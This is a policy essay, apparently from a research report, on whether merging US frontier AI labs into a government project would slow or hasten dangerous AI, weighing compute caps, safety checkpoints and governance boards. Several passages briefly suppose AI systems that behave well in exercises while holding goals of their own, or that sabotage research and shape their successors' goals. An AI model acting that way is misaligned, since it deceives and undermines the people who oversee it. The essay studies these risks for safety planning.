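Suppose, using invented figures, that a six-month pause would cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and raise the chance that China wins by 15. Officials who think a Chinese victory is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) should pause, because 10 is more than half of 15. Officials who think the two are equally bad (*e* = 1) should continue. But if a merger widened the lead so much that the pause raised China's chance by only 5 points, even officials who think the two equally bad should pause. Consolidation could make a government more willing to pause by lengthening its lead, or less willing by making the contest a matter of national honor.

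Officials have to act on estimates of *a* and *b*, which may be wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. American leaders overestimated Germany's bomb project and underestimated the Soviet one, and both mistakes led them to speed up their own work. James Fearon, also in the volume, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or defend itself perfectly against one. An official who believed him would have less to fear from coming second and so more reason to wait.

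Annual appropriations also reward speed, because the lab has to show Congress progress each year, and a year of safety work at the threshold may produce little that legislators can see. In March 1945, with the cost of the atomic bomb nearing $2 billion, James Byrnes warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. Projects that look stalled can also lose their funding. Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Managers who remembered that might keep training larger models to show progress. A tight budget could still slow the lab by limiting its chips, but the pace would then depend on money rather than danger.

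Career incentives similarly discourage slowing down. An official who orders a pause will be blamed if China gets ahead, but can't prove it if the pause prevents a catastrophe. Investors and executives in private companies face some of the same imbalance, but they won't be accused of losing a national contest. Rotblat's account of his colleagues suggests that scientists may also keep quiet about their doubts if voicing them could hurt their chances of getting another job.

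Secrecy would make it harder for anyone outside the lab to object. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing. Few people knew about the hydrogen bomb debate until a senator mentioned the weapon on television in November 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission later took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its original charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although its final decision in 1954 rested on his character and associations. A classified AI lab could similarly keep its safety incidents from the public, whereas in 2026 much of what outsiders know about incidents at AI companies comes from the companies' own reports.

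Military demand could most directly replace pressure from customers. The Cairo Review describes a dispute in early 2026 in which the Pentagon objected to limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models. Anthropic accepted lawful national-security work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By June, press reports suggested that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review predicts that once cyber operations, targeting or logistics depend on frontier models, the state will insist on guaranteed access and the power to override a developer's objections.

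A public lab would have no outside vendor to say no. Commanders who had built plans around the next model would argue against postponing it, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1950. Military users could also slow the lab a little, because they would use some of its compute and need systems that do what they are told. Generals have good reason to reject an unreliable agent, but perhaps less reason to worry about one that behaves well in every exercise and has goals of its own.

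### What would favor caution

A public lab would have no shareholders waiting for growth. That advantage has grown since Anthropic sold its shares to the public in mid-November. But investors do not always punish delay. On November 30, the day Anthropic said it would put off training a new model for at least six weeks, its shares were up more than 10 percent, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares were recovering from a fall, and investors had other news to consider, so one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause.

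The government would lose some of this advantage if it became an investor itself. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, for the number in its title. Tad DeHaven, an analyst there, complained that the referee now has a stake in the teams. A government that owned 10 percent of a frontier lab would profit from the lab's growth while setting its rules. A fully public lab without customers would avoid that conflict because it would have no profits.

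Political accountability could push a government lab toward or away from slowing down. Voters have been pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI because they fear job losses, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, The Business Times wrote. A government lab would face that pressure more directly than a company does. Voters might also be more forgiving of a pause than officials fear.

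But a public lab would most likely sit in the executive branch, where its managers would answer first to the president. Voters also cannot judge its pace if they don't know what it is building. Truman's civilian commission was formally accountable too, and it voted for caution, but Truman overruled it.

A government lab's clearest advantage in slowing down is command authority. A company that wants to pause has to worry about its competitors, lenders and staff, but a president can stop a federal program with an order. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American program to make them, without a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union, which later signed a ban and secretly enlarged its own program. Nixon's decision was easier because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and few officials think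 advanced AI adds so little.

NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire is a more hopeful example. After the fire killed three astronauts during a ground test on January 27, 1967, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon and had an end-of-decade deadline. No AI company has paused for nearly that long so far. So a government project can stop for safety even in a race. But NASA stopped after three visible deaths, and its managers knew what had gone wrong and how to fix it. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon, on a schedule it had moved up partly because of reports that Soviet cosmonauts might get there first.

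The American government has also used its authority to hold back an AI model. In 2026 it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it believed someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud division had apparently raised the alarm, that the government gave no specifics, and that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. Officials, spy agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised the procedure.

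The episode is some evidence that officials will act on a safety concern over a developer's objections. But their concern was misuse by outsiders, and they restricted who could use a finished model without stopping Anthropic from building the next one. A public lab could refuse to release anything and still develop new models at full speed, which is close to what the speed objection predicts.

### The US government's stance in December 2026

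The administration that would own an American public lab today does not want to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September 12 essay, Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) quoted the president as saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and that he and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". On that view, the safeguard against a reckless pace is the president's judgment, and a public lab would give the president much more to decide.

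On September 29 the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only superhuman AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

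The companies and the government have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a December 3 meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls that should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The published milestones do not limit how fast a company may train its next model.

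Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The force will not operate as a research laboratory, so it is not the start of a public lab.

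Clayton has given the most careful version of the administration's reasoning. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that AFP repeated. He argued that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would make it easier to deal with them. Forethought also wants a longer lead, but so that some of it could be used for a pause. Clayton did not say how far ahead the country would have to be before it could safely stop, and without such a figure his argument supports going faster however large the lead is.

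Diplomacy with China has not changed this. Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy. He said American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. If the restrictions work, they will lengthen the American lead and give a future public lab more time it could use to slow down.

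Talk of public ownership has so far been about shares. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when he raised the idea in June. *‘Maybe I should do it’* (Mint, 2026) reports that in July Sam Altman discussed offering the government 5 percent of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies give similar stakes to a government-run fund. Asked again by *TIME* in the fall, Trump answered "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In late November he said it was probably not too late to take a stake in Nvidia as well. Such stakes would not merge the companies, but they would give the Treasury a share in the winner's gains.

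Other officials describe an industry that stays private. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that when the Justice Department set up its own task force on criminal and foreign misuse of AI in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". An executive order earlier in the year rejected licensing for frontier models and instead let companies voluntarily give the government access for 30 days before release.

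So the administration's present stance is weak evidence about how a public lab would behave, especially as nobody in the administration has proposed one. A government that changed its mind enough to merge the companies might also have changed its mind about speed. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward much tighter control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A lab founded because a company had lost control of a dangerous model would probably begin with orders to be careful, while one founded after a Chinese breakthrough would begin with orders to catch up and would have no lead that allowed it to slow down. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which mentions "potential nationalization"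 among possible responses to superintelligence, does not rule out either origin.

For an American lab created under the current president, R3 seems more likely false than true. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and several forecasts in earlier sections put the threshold before or not long after that date. A different president could choose restraint, as Nixon did with biological weapons. The lab's charter would matter too, but the Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that an institution built for civilian control can recommend restraint and still be ordered to go ahead. Anyone who advocates consolidation for the sake of caution therefore has to say who would give the orders when the lab reaches the threshold, and what would stop them from reversing an earlier promise to wait.

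## Rules that could bind a public lab's pace

A law could set a public lab's pace before the lab reached the threshold, so that nobody would have to trust the president or the lab's managers to choose well. Some proposals limit how much compute a developer may use for capability research, the work of making models more capable. Others require a developer to show that its next step is safe before taking it. These rules can settle the dispute over pace only if someone outside the lab can enforce them and the government can't easily drop them.

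### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project would temporarily pause work on more capable models, then let it resume with limits on how companies use their compute. Each company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

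The customer minimum keeps chips busy with work that does not improve the next model. Because a company still earns money from those chips, it has less reason to fight this rule than an order to leave them idle. The change would still be large. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that, judging by one leading lab's 2026 accounts, paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its compute spending. Such a lab would have to more than double that share.

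The safety minimum is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used those chips for capability research would fund the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise if the rule produced safety research without much capability progress.

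Some capability gains would leak out anyway. AI Futures Project assumes that the leak would be worth another 5 percent of compute, which makes 10 percent in all. Gan's model of racing labs includes a formula that turns this figure into a delay:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, and *T* is the length of the takeoff in months. The square root and the powers of 2 come from Gan's assumptions that quadrupling compute doubles research speed and that the chip stock quadruples every year. With *x* at 10, the right-hand side is 1 + 2.24 × 1.83, or about 5.1, and *T* is about 28 months, so the rule would add about ten months to an 18-month takeoff.

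| Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |

The last column assumes that every lab follows the rule and keeps safety research at 5 percent of compute, so a 25 percent safety minimum should lower the risk further. All the percentages depend on the assumed 75 percent at full speed.

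A lab that cut capability research by nine-tenths would not double the length of its takeoff. One reason is that a fixed share of compute, as in Meta's pledge, keeps growing as the lab adds chips. If its compute grew fourfold a year, a lab that made this cut and held research to 5 percent would be back to its original research compute after about 20 months. AI Futures Project accepts that a fixed share adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when extra time is least valuable. It proposes that the government measure the labs' internal models and adjust the minimums as the models improve.

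Auditors working inside the companies, with the same access as privileged employees, would enforce the shares. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. A company could get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models, or by training on its customers' conversations, so the group would ban both. A legal minimum would at least be firmer than a promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and by 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse described that strategy as abandoned.

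### Applying the shares to a public lab

The customer minimum would require a public lab to keep doing the product work that, according to the speed objection, it would drop. It would not undo the effect of pooling compute. If the government merged three equal companies and kept the same percentages, the public lab's 10 percent research share would equal 30 percent of one company's compute. By Gan's formula, its takeoff would last 21 months, so the merger would cancel about seven of the ten months of delay. To keep the full delay, the government would also have to cut the research share by two-thirds.

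The definition of an outside customer would also loosen, because the government could count any use of the lab's models by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies toward the 70 percent. Publication would deter less, because the lab would have no domestic competitors to benefit from its findings, and a classified lab might refuse to publish at all.

A public lab without customers could instead keep capability research at the share of compute the companies gave it, and give safety research all the compute that customers used to receive. In Gan's scenario, this would raise safety research from 5 to 50 percent of compute. Half of the safety learning in that scenario does not depend on compute, and the other half grows with its square root, so the lab would learn about twice as fast. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 32 percent without any delay. Nobody has measured how much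 more a lab would learn with ten times the safety compute, so the 32 percent figure is very uncertain. But the rule would prevent the lab from using the compute freed by ending product work to speed up capability research.

That result depends on limiting capability research as well as raising safety research. When Gan only requires racing companies to devote 25 percent of their resources to safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking resources away from serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. His companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, which probably exaggerates the effect, but a public lab that had given up its customers would be in the same position.

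Companies could also move some compute from customers to safety research without slowing down. In Gan's allocation model, doing this mostly early in the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and every capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. A 70 percent customer minimum works in nearly the opposite way, protecting people only by keeping chips away from capability research.

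### Caps and taxes on research compute

An absolute cap on research compute, unlike a cap on research's share of a lab's compute, does not loosen as the lab buys more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, proposes limiting the total compute each company may use for research and development in a year, counting every experiment and failed run. Companies would also pay a tax on use below the cap. The tax would start at a level of use high enough to spare small developers and rise steeply as use approaches the cap. A third limit, on any single training run, would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

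The cap suits dangers that might appear suddenly, such as losing control of a system, while the tax suits harms that grow gradually with capability. The tax would weaken over time, because companies would be willing to pay more as research became more valuable. felipecalerof sees this as partly an advantage, since it would allow some progress before a large stock of unused compute and ideas built up. A company could earn a higher cap by winning approval for its plan to manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to do safety work.

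Final training runs take only a small part of research compute, so a limit on large runs alone would not restrict most of the work on better algorithms. Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network, along with a rate limit, on the grounds that countries can verify and enforce only unambiguous limits.

Even a cap on all research compute might not slow algorithmic progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged past innovations, examined how many of them developers could still have made under various limits on computation or hardware, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. It tested each innovation against the limit separately, so it is weaker evidence about an annual cap, which restricts how many ideas a lab can try. *The Closing Window*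 (2026) argues that, in the longer term, new methods that need far less compute could make limits on training obsolete, and that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research directly. Rules aimed at human researchers would become much less effective once AI systems did the research.

A government agency would have to enforce the cap, probably using the companies' own records of chip use. It could subtract the compute spent on customers from a company's total and compare the remainder with what the company reported. A company might evade the cap by labeling research compute as customer use or by splitting into several firms, each with its own allowance. Caps on each company would bind only the leaders, so weaker competitors could catch up.

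Consolidation would remove some of these problems. A single lab couldn't split itself to gain a second allowance, and it would have no domestic followers. If the government gave the public lab the same cap it would have given a single company, pooling chips and ending product work wouldn't increase research compute, so the lab would have no speed advantage from compute.

The tax would do little to a public lab, because the government would be paying itself. It would discourage research only if Congress refused to raise the lab's budget to cover the tax.

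### Limits on research models and on risk

AI Futures Project also suggests limiting recursive self-improvement directly. Companies could use AI systems for AI research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a new model could help build its successor, and also when it could sabotage research or shape the next model's goals. The faster AI would otherwise improve itself, the more the rule would slow it down.

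To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which AI Futures Project expects to be workable after some trial and error. The rule would work equally well on one lab or five, but applying it to a public lab without customers would lose one of its benefits. Companies would probably release a model to the public before using it for research, which would give everyone else time to respond.

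AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's future risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and it would gain by choosing a safer design that cost more to run. In the group's example, the rule cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group itself says a monthly risk of 1 percent is extraordinarily high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

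A merger would lower the total risk if the ceiling stayed the same. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1 percent a month would together expose the public to about 3 percent, while one lab would expose it to 1 percent. But the rule depends on honest judgment. AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The government would run a public lab, pay for its assessments and decide what happened when it exceeded the ceiling. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

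### One body for the largest training runs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes a hybrid "Pre-Training Project" that would centralize only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Only this project could increase the *effective compute* used in pre-training, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Apart from that, it could only test models for safety and build AI agents for its own research. Davidson would leave all commercial work to private companies, preferably more than five.

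The ban on selling AI services is meant to limit the project's power more than its speed. The project would have no profits to spend on lobbying, and competition among the companies would hold prices down. The monopoly would also end the domestic race to enlarge training runs, although Davidson acknowledges that an international race could continue.

The proposal does not set a pace for the project. With no customers and a monopoly on the most expensive stage, the project would be very much like the lab described in the speed objection. If the government wanted it to go slowly, it would have to add a cap or a system of checkpoints.

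The companies could also get around the monopoly. They would keep the right to fine-tune models and build software around them, and some recent gains have come from training done after pre-training. The reinforcement learning run that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was large enough to count as frontier work by itself. To enforce the monopoly, inspectors would have to judge whether a company's new algorithm had raised its effective compute, which is much harder than counting chips. Davidson wants more work on whether the limits on the project would hold. Unlike share rules and caps, his plan requires consolidation, at least of pre-training.

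### Checkpoints and a board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safety features for a fully centralized project but takes no position on whether the government should create one. She announces four priorities but lists only three: finding out how hard alignment is, keeping open the option of abandoning rapid development, and planning for the world after AGI. The second is the most directly relevant to pace.

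Her seven features are channels for reporting danger, pause protocols, a board, internal audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a project to develop treaty verification methods, and a plan for automated research. The pause protocols, the board and the research plan would directly limit the lab's pace.

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before and after pre-training, before using a new model internally, and before giving a model wider access to data or computers. At each one, the technical team would have to present positive evidence of safety, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses because she thinks researchers may be able to train very advanced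 models before they can produce such evidence for them. If the project followed the protocols strictly, it would advance only as fast as safety science did.

The plan for automated research would set a hard limit on how much AI systems could speed up the project's work. The rationale is that if they made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. The plan does not include a figure for the limit.

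Congress would give a board of technical experts, under civilian leadership, legal authority to approve or reject the training of large models. The president could order an immediate halt, but the board would decide whether training could resume. Under that arrangement, Truman could have stopped the hydrogen bomb program but not started it over his advisers' objections.

The board could fail even if the law stayed in place. One model for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. A president who wanted speed could nominate experts who thought the danger was small. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that worry about competitors could influence the board's tolerance for risk, even if its legal job was only to judge technical safety. She would separate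 the officials who track China's progress from the people building the AI, so that the builders could not exaggerate a threat to justify hurrying.

Rules that came from the president alone would be the easiest to repeal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their safety tests on very large models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, although a Congress alarmed by a Chinese breakthrough could amend it quickly. Private companies under a cap would also lobby for repeal.

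These features do not require consolidation either. Hastings-Woodhouse's closest precedent for a board with binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors owned by many separate companies. Congress could have an AI commission enforce the same checkpoints at every frontier lab.

### What a merger would add

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an important advantage of a single project is that it could adopt one set of pause thresholds without worrying that less careful competitors would overtake it. Her example is Anthropic's policy, which let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. But a law that imposed the same thresholds on every American company would remove that worry about domestic competitors. Gan's common rule, which makes the takeoff much longer, binds three labs that remain separate. The claim that only a single lab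 can slow down is therefore wrong if it means that rivalry makes a domestic slowdown impossible, though rivalry does make it hard for one company to slow down alone.

A narrower argument for merging is that companies have more reason than a public lab to cheat on a common rule. A company that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of leading the market, while a public lab would have no domestic market to win. A merger would also remove the need to inspect several companies or to settle whether competition law lets them agree on a pace. How much these advantages matter depends on how well auditors can detect cheating. If new algorithms let companies do dangerous research on few chips, enforcement would become much harder and the case for merging stronger. But the same change would make it easier for newcomers to start such research outside the public lab.

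Separate companies also make some kinds of enforcement easier. AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors, but after a merger there would be no other companies to provide them. Its publication rule also relies on competitors to make cheating unprofitable. A government that broke its own limits would have to punish itself, whereas a regulator that supervises companies is at least a separate institution.

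IFP's approach would also leave the companies separate. Once automated AI research passed a set danger threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to safety work or to serving customers. IFP wants to avoid any regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse, and a public lab would give officials far more power than an auditor has. Laws regulating the companies face political obstacles too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but still fairly pessimistic about both.

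Domestic rules don't change what China does. AI Futures Project estimates that American limits alone could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. That maximum of about a year also applies to a national public lab, unless pooled compute gives it a longer lead.

A merger could make the international agreement harder to reach, because countries would need to check each other's work. *The Closing Window* warns that states unwilling to open military data centers to inspectors may also refuse access to classified AI research, and a public lab modeled on the Manhattan Project would be classified. Axios describes an AI Futures Project plan for a ten-year delay in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except their trained models, so that outsiders could check their work.

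## What advocates of consolidation rely on

The safety case for consolidation depends on a public lab having few rivals and choosing to go slowly, but many people who want a government AI project argue for it on other grounds. Some want the project to be fast, some want time for safety work, and others mainly want to take AI out of private hands. The objection that a public lab might develop capabilities faster matters most to the second group. Several of the best-known proposals would not merge the labs.

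### Advocates who want speed

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI as its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. They also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

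Neither measure would merge the companies or give the government ownership of them, and the companies could even compete for the contracts. The DX rating could still have one effect that the speed objection predicts, because chips ordered for the program would arrive before chips ordered to serve ordinary customers. The fully centralized project that Hastings-Woodhouse studies goes further than what the commissioners asked for.

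The commissioners wrote that whichever country gains a lead in technologies that reward the first mover will tip the balance of power in its favor and benefit economically for decades. They also judged that the United States was already ahead of China in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips, so they were asking the leader to speed up. They listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's handicaps. That criticism is hard to reconcile with reading their recommendation as a plan for a state-run lab, though easier to reconcile with a program that pays private companies.

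The commissioners mention pace once in their recommendation, where they ask Congress to support the companies "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". By that wording, the right pace depends on how fast China is moving, not on how dangerous the systems are. They named no point at which the program would stop. If a critic told them that the program would bring superhuman AI sooner, they could agree and call that success, unless the critic also persuaded them of O4, the premise that arriving sooner is more dangerous. They did not claim that a government program would be safer than the companies, so their recommendation does not support the safety case.

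Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also wanted speed, but he had other reasons for a government project. In "The Project", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into one (the quotation marks are his). He expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture of the labs, the cloud companies and the government, than outright nationalization. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. That would be consolidation, because the government would direct the merged project even if the companies still formally existed.

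Of Aschenbrenner's arguments, security comes closest to justifying consolidation by itself. He expected China to steal the labs' algorithms and trained models unless the government vetted and monitored the researchers and guarded the data centers. He wrote that this was, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. He also thought that superintelligence would, at least at first, be the most powerful of all weapons, and that a democratic government should command it rather than a chief executive, citing the courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders. Faster capability growth doesn't weaken either argument, because neither depends on how fast the project goes.

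His safety argument does depend on pace. He wrote that competition could push all the companies to race through the period when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and that at least some would neglect safety. He thought the country might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which would require the Western labs to coordinate. He doubted that regulation could manage it, because he expected the situation to change every week. He therefore relied on C1, the premise that rivalry makes labs hurry, and on a limited version of the own-pace reply, in which the project can wait only as long as its lead over China allows.

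Aschenbrenner also accepted most of what the objector predicts. The project would gather the best scientists and every chip it could find, and whoever ran it would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". It would not make products in this first period, and companies would return to civilian uses once the worst danger had passed. This is close to O2 and O3, the premises that a public lab would drop product work and would arrive sooner, but he offered these points as reasons for the project. A fast project that kept its secrets would have the lead he wanted the country to be able to use.

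He gave little reason to expect that anyone would use it. In his example, officials have ambiguous safety measurements and are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when they hear that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should do. He wanted a chain of command serious enough to make such choices, but admitted he was not confident that a government project would be competent. His essay therefore leaves open R3, the premise that the lab would choose a safer pace.

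Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he was right, a pause that gives up three months is harder to justify. Officials who think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster should accept the delay only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises China's chance of winning. That is plausible if the project is 17 months ahead, as in the earlier worked example, but much less plausible if it is four months ahead.

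He presented his main claim as a prediction that a government project was coming whether or not people liked it. But he also called it the only sane option and wanted it to start early, so that the government would have a couple of years to improve security and build a working merged lab. With the trillions of dollars he wanted behind it, the merged lab could keep its extra speed for much longer than it could on an ordinary budget. He forecast that the project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, Washington has a Super Intelligence Force but no merged lab.

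### Advocates who want time for safety

Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI argue for a single national agency. They reason that AGI is a winner-takes-all contest, so companies put capabilities ahead of alignment for fear that someone else will get there first. They want the government to ban private companies from training very large models, encourage other countries to do the same, and hire the researchers into one agency to build aligned AGI. They expect this agency to be more capable than any of the companies and, with less to fear from competitors, to spend relatively more of its time on alignment.

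This is the simplest form of the own-pace reply, and it starts with the concession that the agency would move faster. Its weak point is the word "relatively", because an agency that gives a larger share of its effort to safety may still know little more about safety when it reaches the threshold, since it gets there sooner.

Suppose three equal companies each put 50 percent of its chips into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, the shares in Gan's full-speed scenario. The government merges them into one agency, which keeps the capability share at 50 percent but triples the safety share to 15 percent. The agency has three times as many chips on capabilities as one company had, and nine times as many on safety. On Gan's assumptions, nine times the chips make safety learning twice as fast. If people still do most of the research, capabilities advance 1.7 times as fast, and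 the agency reaches the threshold knowing only about 15 percent more about safety than one company would have. If AI systems do most of the research, capabilities advance 2.3 times as fast, and the agency reaches the threshold knowing about 12 percent less.

The calculation leaves out what the three companies would have learned from each other's safety research, and including it would make the agency look worse. It also rests on Gan's untested assumptions. But it shows that tripling the safety share isn't enough for the agency to come out well ahead. The agency would also have to hold back its capability research or wait at the threshold.

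The premise that the first to build AGI wins everything causes a second difficulty, because it gives the agency as much reason to fear a Chinese lab as OpenAI has to fear Anthropic. Other governments could respond to the American ban by setting up agencies of their own. The argument works best if competition between companies is fiercer than competition between countries, or if the agency starts well ahead. Supporters also hope that a government agency would be more likely to align AGI with someone who cares about the public, but that depends on who is in charge. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a merger also makes room for safety work, but only after officials have decided to slow down.

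A more demanding proposal would also end competition between countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international lab that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to block any training run above a set size outside the lab. The suggested limit, 10^24 operations, is a thousandth of the starting limit in Forethought's plan for an international project, and MAGIC would lower it as algorithms became more efficient. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal everywhere.

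The lab's main task would be to build AI "as safely as possible" rather than as soon as possible. It would begin with systems about as capable as the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and know their limits. Once it had a provably safe system at that level, it would slowly move on to more capable ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. This rule would write R3 into the lab's mandate, and it is stricter than any rule a company has adopted.

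Hausenloy and colleagues favor a monopoly not only to prevent haste but also because they expect safer designs to be less capable, a loss they call a "safety tax". They think these designs could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power. Slowing every company down equally would not solve this, because each would still do better with the stronger model that is harder to understand. A lab with no competitors could choose a different, safer kind of system.

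The speed objection has little force against MAGIC if the lab has to stop whenever it lacks proof of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that one centralized and secretive institution might be inefficient, and they do not promise that MAGIC would be fast. They concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated labs, each free to set its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure than a single lab.

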